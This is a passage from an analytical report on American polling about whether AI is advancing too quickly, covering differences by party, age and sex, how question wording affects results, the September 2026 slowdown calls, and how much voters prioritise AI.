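The 65% is still a better headline figure than the 74%. It is the share of citizens who said AI was advancing too quickly when they could also say they didn't know, as 12% did. The 74% is useful for comparing polls, but a news report that "three quarters of Americans" think AI is advancing too fast would count people who never said so. The early May figure of 71% has a milder version of the same problem, because it probably includes some people who would have preferred not to answer. By any of these figures, a clear majority of citizens thought AI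 was advancing too quickly.

The "too slow" share is the only part of the result that these choices barely affect. It was 2% in early May, when the poll offered no "don't know" answer, and 1% to 2% afterwards, when it did. This makes undecided people a less likely explanation for the 6% to 8% in the Fox News and AP-NORC polls, and the mention of the United States in those two questions a rather more likely one.

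### Other YouGov surveys

A longer series from YouGov would make it much easier to tell a trend from a change in the questionnaire, but its other AI surveys are of little help. None of the 19 questions published from its March 2024 survey concerns the pace of AI or whether to slow it down, though YouGov did not report another 62 questions. The spring 2026 survey also has no such question among its first 21, which cover subjects such as trust, jobs and regulation.

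YouGov and *The Economist* polled Americans about AI again from 18 to 21 September. YouGov's article on the results is titled *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Rising concern about AI's risks does not necessarily mean that the "too fast" share rose as well, because someone who already thought in July that AI was advancing too quickly could become much more worried by September and still give the same answer about its speed.

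## Whether parties, age groups and the sexes agree

In every poll with published results for those groups, Democrats worry more than Republicans about the speed of AI, and women worry more than men. Results by age are inconsistent across polls. In early May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, the shares were 71% and 66% (YouGov, 2026). The table shows the share of each group on the slower or more careful side in these and other polls, or only the direction of the difference where the pollster published no percentages.

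| Poll | Kind of question | Democrats / Republicans | Oldest / youngest | Women / men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall for Gallup, spring 2025 | Trade-off | 88% / 79% | | |
| AURN News on Axios Harris, May 2025 | Trade-off | | 91% / 74% | |
| Balara for Fox News, December 2025 | Trade-off | Democrats higher | Youngest higher | Women higher |
| Fox News, January 2026 | Pace | Democrats higher | Oldest higher | Women higher |
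| Gottfried and colleagues for Pew, February 2026 | Pace | | 61% to 65% at every age | 68% / 58% |
| YouGov, 9 to 11 May 2026 | Pace | 77% / 68% | 79% / 64% | |
| YouGov, 29 May to 1 June 2026 | Pace | 71% / 66% | | |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Trade-off | 74% / 62% | 78% / 55% | 71% / 66% |
| YouGov, July 2026 | Pace | 68% / 56% | | |
| Labow for AP-NORC, September 2026 | Pace | 76% / 54% | Youngest higher | |

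In every poll that reported percentages for each party, majorities of both took the slower or more careful side. The lowest figure was 54%, among Republicans in September.

### Whether the party gap is widening

The table's first and last gaps between the parties, 9 points in 2025 and 22 in September 2026, come from different questions. Gallup asked about keeping safety rules and AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI, so the larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that the parties are moving apart.

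The party figures are also imprecise. AP-NORC (2026) reported margins of error of 5.8 points for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans in a January 2026 poll. The September poll had more respondents from each party, so its margins should have been about 4.2 and 4.7 points. The margin of error for the gap between the parties would then be about 6 points, so the true gap was probably between 16 and 28 points.

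YouGov's party gaps are less precise. Each party makes up about a third of its sample, so the margin of error is about 6 points for each party, more than 8 for the gap between them and about 12 for a change in that gap. The gap's movement from 9 to 5 to 12 points over the three polls could therefore easily be chance. The share of Republicans answering "too quickly" fell by 10 points between June and July, slightly more than sampling error would usually produce. But the share of Independents saying so rose by 6 points, and when three groups are compared, chance alone will produce at least one change as large as the Republicans' about one time in seven.

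YouGov's gap averages about 9 points across the three polls, with a margin of error of about 5 points. AP-NORC's gap is 13 points larger. The margin of error for that difference is about 8 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

YouGov's early May poll is the best match for AP-NORC's September poll, because in both almost everyone had to choose one of three substantive answers. Democrats answered almost identically in the two polls (77% and 76% said AI was developing "too fast"), but the share of Republicans who said so was 14 points lower in AP-NORC's poll.

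AP-NORC counts people who lean towards a party as members of it, while YouGov reports Independents separately, but this can't explain much of the difference between their figures for Republicans. In Pew's panel, 28% of adults call themselves Republicans and another 18% lean that way. If AP-NORC's sample had a similar mix and 68% of its committed Republicans answered "too fast", as in YouGov's poll, a combined figure of 54% would mean that only about a third of the leaners gave that answer. That seems unlikely, because 69% of Independents in YouGov's poll did.

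The phrase "in the U.S." in AP-NORC's question is a more plausible explanation, because it may bring China to mind. Fortune reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries like China highly important. Some respondents may also have thought the question was about President Trump's policy, which 67% of adults disapproved of.

Party differences on AI seem to depend on whose policy people think they are judging. In June 2026, AIPI told likely voters that the federal government was already working with companies to test advanced models, and asked whether they supported such testing. 65% of Republicans did, compared with 56% of Democrats. Three questions later, when AIPI set safety reviews against helping companies develop AI quickly, 74% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans supported the reviews. The same people answered both questions, so a difference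 in samples can't explain the reversal. The party gap on testing is fragile, though, because Trump and Harris voters supported it almost equally, at 61% and 60%.

The gap may also have actually widened over the summer, if some of Trump's supporters followed him in opposing a slowdown. Partisans have changed their views of AI policy before. According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, while among Democrats it rose by 20 points to 74%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, which probably explains most of that reversal. But the parties also came to differ by 12 points in their confidence in AI companies, after barely differing in 2024.

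If the gap between the parties over pace widened, it probably did so late. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of a random-sample panel, the first in February and March and the second in June and July, with 1,241 people answering both. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, so the gap was 24 points in spring and 22 in summer. Regulation is a different subject from pace, and the second survey ended two months before AP-NORC's. But the spring survey shows that the parties could differ by more than 20 points over AI before the summer's argument about slowing it down.

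The evidence for a widening gap between the parties over the pace of AI development comes mainly from one poll, whose wording may have put off Republicans in particular. AP-NORC could test whether the gap is widening by asking the same question again.

The Republican majority is less certain than the Democratic one. AP-NORC's 54% has a margin of error of almost 5 points, so the true share could be just under half. YouGov's 56% in July makes a narrow majority more likely, since two pollsters with different panels got nearly the same figure. Few other Republicans seem to want AI to go faster. In YouGov's June poll, 28% of Republicans called the pace about right, and only 6% either thought it too slow or didn't know.

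### Why the results by age conflict

In the Axios Harris poll, baby boomers were the most cautious (91%), followed by Generation X (77%), but Generation Z (74%) was more cautious than millennials (63%). YouGov's early May poll and AIPI's June poll also found the oldest group the most cautious. In December 2025, however, Fox News found that voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to prefer careful development. Fortune reports that AP-NORC's September poll also found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older.

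Small sample sizes within age groups account for some of the conflict. If people under 30 and people over 65 each make up about a fifth of YouGov's sample, the margin of error for its 15-point age gap is about 10 points. Pew's groups are larger, with margins of error of 4.3 points for adults under 30 and 3.0 for those 65 and over. All its age groups were within 4 points of each other, so its data are consistent with no age difference. They are also just about consistent with YouGov's data, if the real gap is modest and the two pollsters erred in opposite directions.

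The difference between using AI and developing it might explain why Fox's two polls had conflicting results, but it doesn't explain the differences among the other polls. YouGov asked about AI "advancing" and found older people more worried, while AP-NORC asked about AI "developing" and found the opposite. Trade-off wording doesn't explain the differences either, since older people were more cautious in two of the three trade-off polls that give results by age and less cautious in the third.

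Concern about national security explains the trade-off polls better. Older voters leaned towards the answer that mentioned China in Fox's December poll and the one that mentioned attacks in AIPI's, even though the two answers took opposite sides on speed. AIPI's survey also asked voters to choose between keeping AI away from America's enemies and giving developers freedom to innovate, and 87% of those aged 65 and over chose the first, compared with 54% of those under 35. The Harris question mentioned no foreign rival, so older people had no security reason to prefer speed.

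This can't explain the conflict among the pace questions, which mention no threats. The "not sure" option could explain why Pew and YouGov differ, because older people are more often undecided about AI. When Pew asked about AI's effect on society, 21% of those 65 and over weren't sure, against 8% of those under 30. If they were undecided about pace at the same rates, and 63% of each group answered "too quickly", the shares among people with an opinion would be about 80% of the old and 68% of the young. In early May, YouGov offered no "not sure" option and found 79% and 64%.

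So the two polls may be recording much the same opinions. But AP-NORC apparently didn't offer "not sure" either, and by this reasoning it should also have found older people more worried. Unless the "concern" in the AP's story covers more than pace, some other factor must be contributing to the difference.

The polls may differ because their panels include different kinds of young people. In YouGov's June poll, 45% of adults under 45 expected AI to affect their own lives positively and 32% negatively. Pew's young respondents were gloomier, with 20% of adults under 30 expecting a positive effect on themselves and 37% a negative one. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 thought AI would be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The questions and age bands differ, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that young people who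 volunteer for an opt-in panel may think differently about AI from those a pollster recruits at random, perhaps because volunteers for online surveys are more comfortable with technology.

Careless answers from young volunteers could have a similar effect, because random clicking moves a group's results towards an even split. In AIPI's survey, 32% of voters under 35 opposed a bill requiring safety tests, compared with 4% of those 65 and over. But the younger group preferred a ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 64% to 17%, which doesn't look like random clicking. AIPI had also adjusted its results for failed attention checks.

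Fox's January poll is the main evidence that the panels aren't the cause. It sampled voters at random and still found those over 65 more likely than those under 30 to think the use of AI was moving too quickly. Among voters under 30, 45% said AI had helped them and 28% said it had harmed them, which makes them more like YouGov's young respondents than Pew's. It's hard to judge how strong this evidence is without percentages for the pace question.

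When a poll was taken may also matter, because young people are becoming more worried about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that concern about AI in daily life rose mainly between 2021 and 2023 among people aged 30 and over, but was still rising among younger adults in June 2026. Gallup (2026) found that opinions had become more negative during the year, particularly among young adults. If this affects their views on pace too, an age gap like the one in the 2025 Harris poll should shrink or reverse, and AP-NORC's September result would be consistent with that. But the order of the polls doesn't support a simple reversal over time, because Fox found the young more cautious in December 2025 and YouGov found the old more cautious in May 2026.

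Most people under 30 also favor slower AI development. Support among them was 64% in YouGov's early May poll and at least 61% in Pew's, so age affects how large the majority is more than whether there is one.

### Women and men

The difference between women and men is the most consistent of the three. In Pew's survey, 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 10 points with a margin of error of about 3. Men were about 10 points more likely to say the pace was about right, and few people of either sex thought it was too slow. Both Fox polls had the same pattern.

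In AIPI's June question, women preferred safety reviews to quick development by only 5 points more than men did, partly because more women were unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, 84% of women and 73% of men preferred safety reviews, a gap as wide as Pew's.

Party can explain only a little of the gap between women and men. In AIPI's sample, 43% of women and 27% of men were Democrats, while 31% of women and 38% of men were Republicans. If support depended only on party, and people in neither party fell halfway between Democrats and Republicans, AP-NORC's 22-point party gap would produce a gap of 2 or 3 points between women and men. YouGov's smaller party gaps would produce a gap of about one point.

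Familiarity with AI is a weak explanation too. In Pew's survey, 27% of men use chatbots daily, compared with 20% of women. But 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots at all, compared with 23% of those 65 and over, and these two groups hardly differ on pace. If using chatbots made people comfortable with the speed of AI, young adults should be much less worried than older ones, unless their more pessimistic expectations cancel out the effect.

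Expectations of AI may better explain the difference between the sexes, since people who expect little good from a technology have less reason to want it soon. Among women, 17% expected AI to affect them positively over the next 20 years and 33% negatively, compared with 29% and 27% of men.

Women are more cautious than men about the speed of AI development but no more supportive of government action. In AIPI's survey, 55% of women and 64% of men supported government safety testing. Almost equal shares opposed it, and more women were unsure. Balara reports that in Fox's December poll, women and younger voters, two of the groups keenest on careful development, preferred to let the technology industry oversee AI, while men and voters over 65 preferred Congress.

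## How stable the majority has been across pollsters and years

The slower or more careful side led the faster side in 23 of the 24 questions in the table below and had a majority in 18. It did not lead in Public First's May 2024 question, in which responsible development could mean letting China take the lead.

"Apparently" means that whether the pollster offered "not sure" is inferred from the published shares, and "unclear" means that it couldn't be inferred. For the two agree-or-disagree items, the last column gives the share who disagreed, many of whom probably didn't want AI to go faster.

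| Kind of question | Date | Pollster | Middle option | "Not sure" | Slower side | Faster side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | May to July 2023 | Sentience Institute (AIMS) | Yes | Yes | 49% | 2.5% |
| Pace (use of AI) | January 2026 | Fox News | Yes | Apparently no | 60% | 6% |
| Pace | February 2026 | Pew Research Center | Yes | Yes | 63% | 2% |
| Pace | 9 to 11 May 2026 | YouGov | Yes | No | 71% | 2% |
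| Pace | 29 May to 1 June 2026 | YouGov | Yes | Yes | 65% | 1% |
| Pace | July 2026 | YouGov | Yes | Apparently yes | 63% | 2% |
| Pace | September 2026 | Labow for AP-NORC | Yes | Apparently no | 64% | 8% |
| Slow-down | March 2023 | Public First | Yes | Yes | 33% | 11% |
| Slow-down ("slowly and deliberately") | July 2023 | AIPI | Unclear | Unclear | 82% | 8% |
| Slow-down | July 2023 | AIPI | Unclear | Unclear | 72% | 12% |
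| Slow-down (agree or disagree) | July 2023 | AIPI | No | Apparently yes | 62% | 26% |
| Slow-down (seven-point scale) | January 2024 | Verasight | Yes | Apparently no | 47% | 24% |
| Slow-down (agree or disagree) | May 2024 | AIPI | No | Yes | 50% | 33% |
| Slow-down (forced choice) | May 2024 | AIPI | No | No | 83% | 17% |
| Slow-down | May 2024 | Public First | Yes | Apparently yes | About a third | A small minority |
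| Trade-off (two messages) | March 2023 | Data for Progress | No | Unclear | 56% | 35% |
| Trade-off (two risks) | Spring 2023 | Ipsos | No | Unclear | 75% | 21% |
| Trade-off | September 2023 | AIPI | No | No | 71% | 29% |
| Trade-off (limits or speed) | May 2024 | America's New Majority Project | No | Yes | 66% | 19% |
| Trade-off (China) | May 2024 | Public First | No | Yes | 35% | 43% |
| Trade-off | April and May 2025 | Gallup | No | Yes | 80% | 9% |
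| Trade-off | May 2025 | Axios Harris | No | No | 77% | 23% |
| Trade-off | December 2025 | Fox News | No | Apparently no | 80% | 19% |
| Trade-off (safety reviews) | June 2026 | AIPI | No | Apparently yes | 69% | 19% |

In September 2023, AI Impacts concluded from that year's polls that most people prefer slowing AI progress to accelerating it. More people still favor slowing it than accelerating it, but many say they are content with the current pace when a poll offers that option.

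### How far pollsters agree

Slow-down questions produced the widest range of support, from 33% to 83%. Support was 33%, about a third and 47% on the three that clearly had a middle option, and between 50% and 83% on AIPI's questions without one. Results on the trade-off questions, excluding the one about China, ranged from 56% to 80%. Pollsters who asked about pace in 2026 got much closer results, from 60% to 71%, probably because they all offered nearly the same three answers.

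The most closely matched polls from different pollsters are Pew's from February and YouGov's from 29 May to 1 June, which had almost the same wording and answer options. Pew found 63% and YouGov 65%, a difference within the 3.8-point margin of error for comparing the two. So whether a panel is random or volunteer doesn't seem to matter much to the overall result here.

Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% are even closer. The margin of error for the difference is √(1.6² + 2.9²), or 3.3 points, so if the two questions were equivalent, the true change between February and September would be between a fall of 2 points and a rise of 4. But the questions differed in their wording and answer options.

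The usual correction for a missing "not sure" option is to recalculate the shares among people who gave an opinion, as with the YouGov polls. The next table shows the recalculated shares for every pace question.

| Poll | No opinion | "Too fast", published | "Too fast", recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, mid-2023 | 19% | 49% | 60% |
| Fox News, January 2026 | about 1% | 60% | 61% |
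| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 16% | 63% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9 to 11 May 2026 | not offered | 71% | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May to 1 June 2026 | 12% | 65% | 74% |
| YouGov, July 2026 | 11% | 63% | 71% |
| Labow for AP-NORC, September 2026 | about 1% | 64% | 65% |

The correction narrows the differences among YouGov's three polls but widens the differences between pollsters. The published figures for 2026 span 11 points, and the recalculated ones span 14. The gap between Pew and AP-NORC grows from one point to 10, so a reader could use the published figures to argue that support held steady between February and September, or the recalculated ones to argue that it fell steeply.

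Undecided respondents can't fully explain the differences, though. In three of the 2026 polls, almost everyone chose one of the three substantive answers, yet the "too fast" share was 60% (Fox), 64% (AP-NORC) and 71% (YouGov in early May). The Fox and AP-NORC shares are within sampling error of each other. YouGov's is 7 points above AP-NORC's and 11 above Fox's, and both gaps exceed the margin of about 4.5 points for each comparison.

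Fox and AP-NORC both used random samples and mentioned the United States in the question, while YouGov used volunteers and named no country. Since the type of panel made little difference between Pew and YouGov, the mention of the country is the likelier cause of the difference. The other answers are consistent with this explanation. AP-NORC and YouGov both found that 27% called the pace about right, but AP-NORC's share for "too fast" was 7 points lower and its share for "too slow" was 6 points higher. It's more plausible that a reminder of national competition moved some people from "too fast" to "about right" and a similar number from "about right" to "too slow" than that many people moved directly from "too fast" to "too slow".

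If so, Pew and AP-NORC match closely partly by coincidence, because leaving out "not sure" raised AP-NORC's figure by about as much as naming the United States lowered it. This explanation fits all six 2026 polls reasonably well, but it was developed after the fact from differences among a handful of polls.

Even then, nobody can assign roughly 5 to 10 points of the difference between polls to a particular cause. Asking about the *use* of AI, or sampling only registered voters, could have lowered Fox's figure, and asking how people *felt* about the pace could have raised YouGov's early May figure. The polls also span nine months of news. A gap of 5 to 10 points between two pollsters is therefore weak evidence that the public has changed its mind.

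### From 2023 to 2026

Support for slower development seems at first to have grown. It fell short of a majority on six questions, all asked between 2023 and May 2024, and had at least 60% on every later question.

But pollsters also changed what they asked. The table has no slow-down questions after May 2024, and slow-down questions with a middle option had produced some of the lowest figures. In 2025 it has only trade-off questions, which tend to produce the highest figures. In 2026 nearly all are pace questions, which produce figures in between. Most of the rise in headline support from a third to four fifths, and of the later drop to under two thirds, therefore reflects the pollsters' choice of question.

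Only two questions about speed were worded consistently enough to compare across years, and neither shows a rise in support for slowing down. Between 2023 and May 2024, support stayed at about a third in Public First's polls. Agreement with AIPI's statement about stopping or significantly slowing AI fell over the same period, though AIPI had changed survey panels. Both comparisons end in May 2024, so they cannot rule out a later rise.

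The two most comparable questions spanning the whole period are the Sentience Institute's mid-2023 question about pace and Pew's from February 2026. Both offered a middle option and a "not sure" option, and the undecided shares were similar, at 19% and 16%. The share answering "too fast" was 14 points higher in Pew's poll, while the share content with the pace was 11 points lower, at 19% compared with 30%. The margin of error for the change in "too fast" is about 3.4 points, so chance can't explain the increase. Excluding undecided respondents leaves the gap almost the same, with 60% answering "too fast" in the earlier poll and 75% in the later one.

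The best evidence for a rise since 2023 is a 14-point difference between two pollsters' results, and it isn't very strong. The two pollsters used different samples and wording, and differences between pollsters produced an 11-point gap in the first nine months of 2026 alone. A real rise of a few points since 2023 seems more likely than not. A rise of the full 14 points is possible, but only if the two pollsters' results are almost perfectly comparable.

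Even if pollsters repeated a question word for word, the answers would be hard to compare across years because AI development itself has changed. A pace question measures the gap between how fast people think AI is moving and how fast they want it to move. Someone comfortable with the progress of 2023 could have answered "about right" then and "too quickly" in 2026 without changing her view of how fast AI should develop.

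Respondents have also become more familiar with AI. According to Pew Research Center, the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 33% in the summer of 2023 to 48% in February 2026, though Pew shortened the question in between. In July 2023, 18% had ever used ChatGPT, while in the 2026 survey 44% said they used it. Many people who gave an opinion on AI's speed in 2023 must have been judging something they had only heard or read about.

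### Two longer series on related attitudes

Nobody has tracked views on pace over the whole period, so the next best check is a question that pollsters have repeated. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has the longest such series. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally.

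| Date | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July and August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew reworded the question after 2021. In the first survey it defined AI for respondents and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the first two rows are not strictly comparable, although their results are nearly the same.

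Concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT spread and AI became a regular subject in the news. It has since stayed within 2 points of that level. The Sentience Institute finished its survey just as Pew was finding this higher concern, so if views on pace had followed concern, "too fast" should have been about as common in 2023 as in 2026. This is a reason to suspect that differences between the pollsters account for much of the 14-point gap between the 2023 and 2026 results.

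The other series is less steady. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) presents Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University, in which people judge whether AI does more harm than good. The share who thought so was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Older adults must therefore account for the overall decline from 2023 to 2025, while young adults turned more negative a year before the overall figure did.

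Semafor treated Gallup's latest result as part of a shift that other surveys had also found, and some do point that way. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026. Part of that rise came from people making up their minds, as the undecided fell from 15% to 9%, but the share among those with an opinion still rose from about 63% to 70%. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

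Pew's measure, however, rose by only 2 points between June 2025 and June 2026, which could easily be chance. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2025 would give the same answer after becoming angry, so the percentage can stay stable while feelings grow stronger. Gallup's question also has a large middle group, the 52% who say AI does equal amounts of harm and good, but people may move out of it more readily when they hear of a specific harm.

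Neither series measures views on pace. Someone who worries about voice-cloning fraud may be more concerned than excited and yet think the speed of progress makes no difference, because today's systems are already good enough for criminals. A doctor may expect AI to do more good than harm and still think it is arriving faster than hospitals can test it. The totals also differ. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, while 52% were more concerned than excited in June and 39% told Gallup that AI does more harm than good. Even if all of that 39% also thought AI was advancing too quickly, about a quarter of adults would have thought so without seeing more harm than good.

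Related attitudes don't always move together. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two 2026 surveys, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, but the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within sampling error. So although Pew's flat trend makes a large change in views on pace since 2023 less likely, it can't rule one out.

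### The slowdown calls of September 2026

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown, which most respondents in these polls seemed to favor. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* dates the first call to 12 September, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown to let safety research catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, warning about AI's threat to humanity, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

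Amodei asked for common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, not a halt. He described the change as going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". A respondent who agreed with him would naturally have told a pollster that AI was developing too fast.

President Trump rejected the idea the next day, arguing that the United States had to keep its lead over China. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he considered the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites other critics, including analysts and former government evaluators, who thought Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. That story appeared on 28 September, the last day of AP-NORC's fieldwork, which had started 11 days after Trump's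 remarks.

The overall figures don't show that the calls changed many minds about pace. YouGov found 63% in July, and AP-NORC later found 64%. But those two polls differ in the same ways as Pew's and AP-NORC's, and the margin of error for the difference is about 4.4 points even before allowing for the wording, so support could have risen or fallen by several points.

The two messages may also have offset each other. Some people may have taken the warnings more seriously because they came from companies that stood to profit from going faster, while some of Trump's supporters may have followed him in the other direction. The executives were also telling most Americans something they already believed, that AI was moving too fast.

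Two other polls from the same month don't settle the matter. The headline result of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This matches what Amodei proposed, but CBS polled after the calls and has no earlier result for comparison. YouGov's poll with *The Economist* of 18 to 21 September found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. A week later, 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. If the two samples are comparable, at least a quarter of Republicans think AI is moving too fast without considering its risks very serious, so the warnings of catastrophe can't be the only source of their view.

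Public attitudes to AI can change quickly, as Pew's 14-point rise in concern showed. A pollster would have to repeat an earlier question exactly to find out whether attitudes changed in September. Pew is best placed to do this, because if it repeated its February question with a sample of the same size, the margin of error for the difference would be only about 2.3 points.

### Evidence from one country

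Pollsters asked only Americans the 24 questions in the table, so the evidence for a majority may not carry over to other countries. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, where they bring jobs, investment and an advantage over rival countries. People elsewhere get fewer of those benefits, which could make them more willing to see AI slow down, or less willing if they think their own country is falling behind.

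## How firmly people hold the preference

People can want AI development to slow down without caring much about the issue. In July 2026, fewer than 4% of registered voters named AI when Pew asked which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. A sceptic could also argue that many people think everything changes too fast, and that agreeing with a pollster requires no commitment.

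### AI as a voting issue

According to AI Impacts, fewer than 1% of Americans considered AI the most important political issue in 2023. In July 2026, 2,779 registered voters answered an open-ended question about political issues. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) lists every topic that at least 4% of them named. The economy led with 29%, followed by government ethics and reform with 9%, and AI is not on the list.

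Many more people name AI when they can choose several issues. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, conducted from 8 to 12 October, in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. That compares with 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran.

A low score on a "one issue" question doesn't show that people hold a view lightly. Only 5% named health care in response to Pew's "one issue" question, although 69% counted it as important in AP-NORC's poll. But AI's 35% in the AP-NORC poll was only half of health care's share.

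Few voters named AI as their top issue on election day. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 named the economy and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, which leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues, including AI.

A preference can be very common and still have little political effect, because each voter has one vote to cover every issue. Suppose that 64 of 100 voters think AI is moving too fast and 8 think it is moving too slowly. Of the 64, 2 would change their vote over the issue, and the other 62 would vote based on prices or health care. If 3 of the 8 would also change their vote over it, a candidate who promises to slow AI down gains 2 votes and loses 3.

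Voters who care about AI may also struggle to find a party they agree with on it. Daniller and colleagues report that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share for any of 12 policy areas. The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit.

Congressional staff seem to have noticed the lack of pressure. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior staffers, 6% expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues, and 93% expected inflation to be. Legislators who hear this from their staff have little reason to spend time on the pace of AI development, even if most of their constituents want it to slow down.

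The low priority voters give AI is therefore good reason to doubt that majority support will change policy soon, but less reason to doubt that the support exists. EconoTimes also reports a late-September Quinnipiac poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed development. If the samples are comparable, at least half of adults held that view without counting AI among the most important issues for their vote.

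AI can matter more to voters when it affects where they live. In Gallup's October survey, according to EconoTimes, 30% of registered voters rated data center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed data centers in their own community.

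People who oppose a local data center don't necessarily want slower AI development. They can object to one nearby and be happy for a company to build it in another state. In March, Quinnipiac University gave opponents of a local data center three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list didn't include slowing AI down, so the poll didn't measure how many had that in mind.

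### Whether everything seems too fast

If Americans said that every kind of change was too fast, their answers about AI would reveal little about AI. The best of several baseline questions comes from Pew Research Center (2023), which asked whether developments in science are changing "our way of life" too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. 33% answered "too quickly", 51% about right and 15% too slowly. The survey covered 8,842 adults in autumn 2023 and used the same panel as the 2026 question on AI.

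The gap between that 33% and the 63% for AI gives a rough estimate of how much of the AI result is specific to AI. If everyone who thinks science is changing life too quickly also thinks AI is advancing too quickly, general wariness could account for at most 33 of the 63 points, and the other 30 would be people who don't think this about science. If the two views were unrelated, 21% of adults (63% of the 33%) would hold both, leaving 42 points specific to AI.

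By this estimate, about half to two-thirds of the majority is specific to AI. The estimate assumes that views on science haven't changed much since 2023. It also leaves out the 16% who weren't sure about AI, an answer Pew didn't offer in the science question. If some of them would otherwise have answered "too quickly", the share specific to AI is larger. The overlap may not reflect general wariness, since some people may have been thinking of ChatGPT when they said in 2023 that science was changing life too quickly.

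Science may be too popular to be a good baseline for AI, though. It includes vaccines and cancer treatments, and in the same Pew survey 57% thought science had had a mostly positive effect on society. A question about smartphones or social media would be a fairer comparison.

Surveys have found a higher baseline by asking Americans, since 1979, whether they agree that "science makes our way of life change too fast". The National Science Foundation's *Science and Technology* reports that agreement was 33% in 2004, 52% in 2014 and 47% in 2022. Agreement was mostly mild in 2016, when 40% agreed and only 11% agreed strongly, according to the foundation.

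In September 2025, the research institution NORC asked 1,122 adults a similar question. Only 29% agreed, down from 41% in an earlier survey, according to NORC's *Americans' Evolving Views on Science* (2025). NORC dates the earlier survey to 1998, but the General Social Survey's codebook entry for what appears to be the same question, *scichng*, gives 1988. Either way, the decline is evidence against the idea that worry about AI is just part of a growing unease about science.

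The highest baseline comes from the polling firm Ipsos. Its March 2026 release, *Americans think they need to keep up with AI*, reports that 66% of respondents believed AI development needs to slow down, but that 80% had said the previous September that the world is changing too fast.

| Source | View | Share who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, September 2025 | The world is changing too fast | 80% |
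| Ipsos, March 2026 | AI development needs to slow down | 66% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| National Science Foundation, 2022 | Science makes life change too fast | 47% |
| Pew Research Center, autumn 2023 | Science is changing life too quickly | 33% |
| NORC, September 2025 | Science makes life change too fast | 29% |

Compared with the Ipsos baseline, AI doesn't stand out, and general wariness could account for the whole 66%. But the Ipsos question is about "the world", which includes wars, prices, politics and manners, and people can find those exhausting without having any view on technology. If the 80% reflected a dislike of change in general, a majority should also have complained about science, but in recent surveys no majority did.

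### Easy agreement

Ipsos found that 66% of respondents believed AI development needs to slow down, while 76% saw an "urgent need" for people to keep up with its rapid advancement. At least 42% must have held both views. Ipsos calls the two results "incongruous", and a sceptic could take them as a sign of acquiescence, where respondents agree with one statement after another.

The two views are compatible, however, because one is about what AI developers should do and the other is about what everyone else has to do in the meantime. An accountant may wish AI development would slow down but still take a course on AI because she doesn't expect that to happen. People who found the pace comfortable would have less reason to call the need urgent.

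Acquiescence could still have raised both figures. A simple model shows by how much. If a is the share of people who agree with any statement, and t is the share of everyone else who really hold the view, then

observed agreement = a + (1 − a) × t

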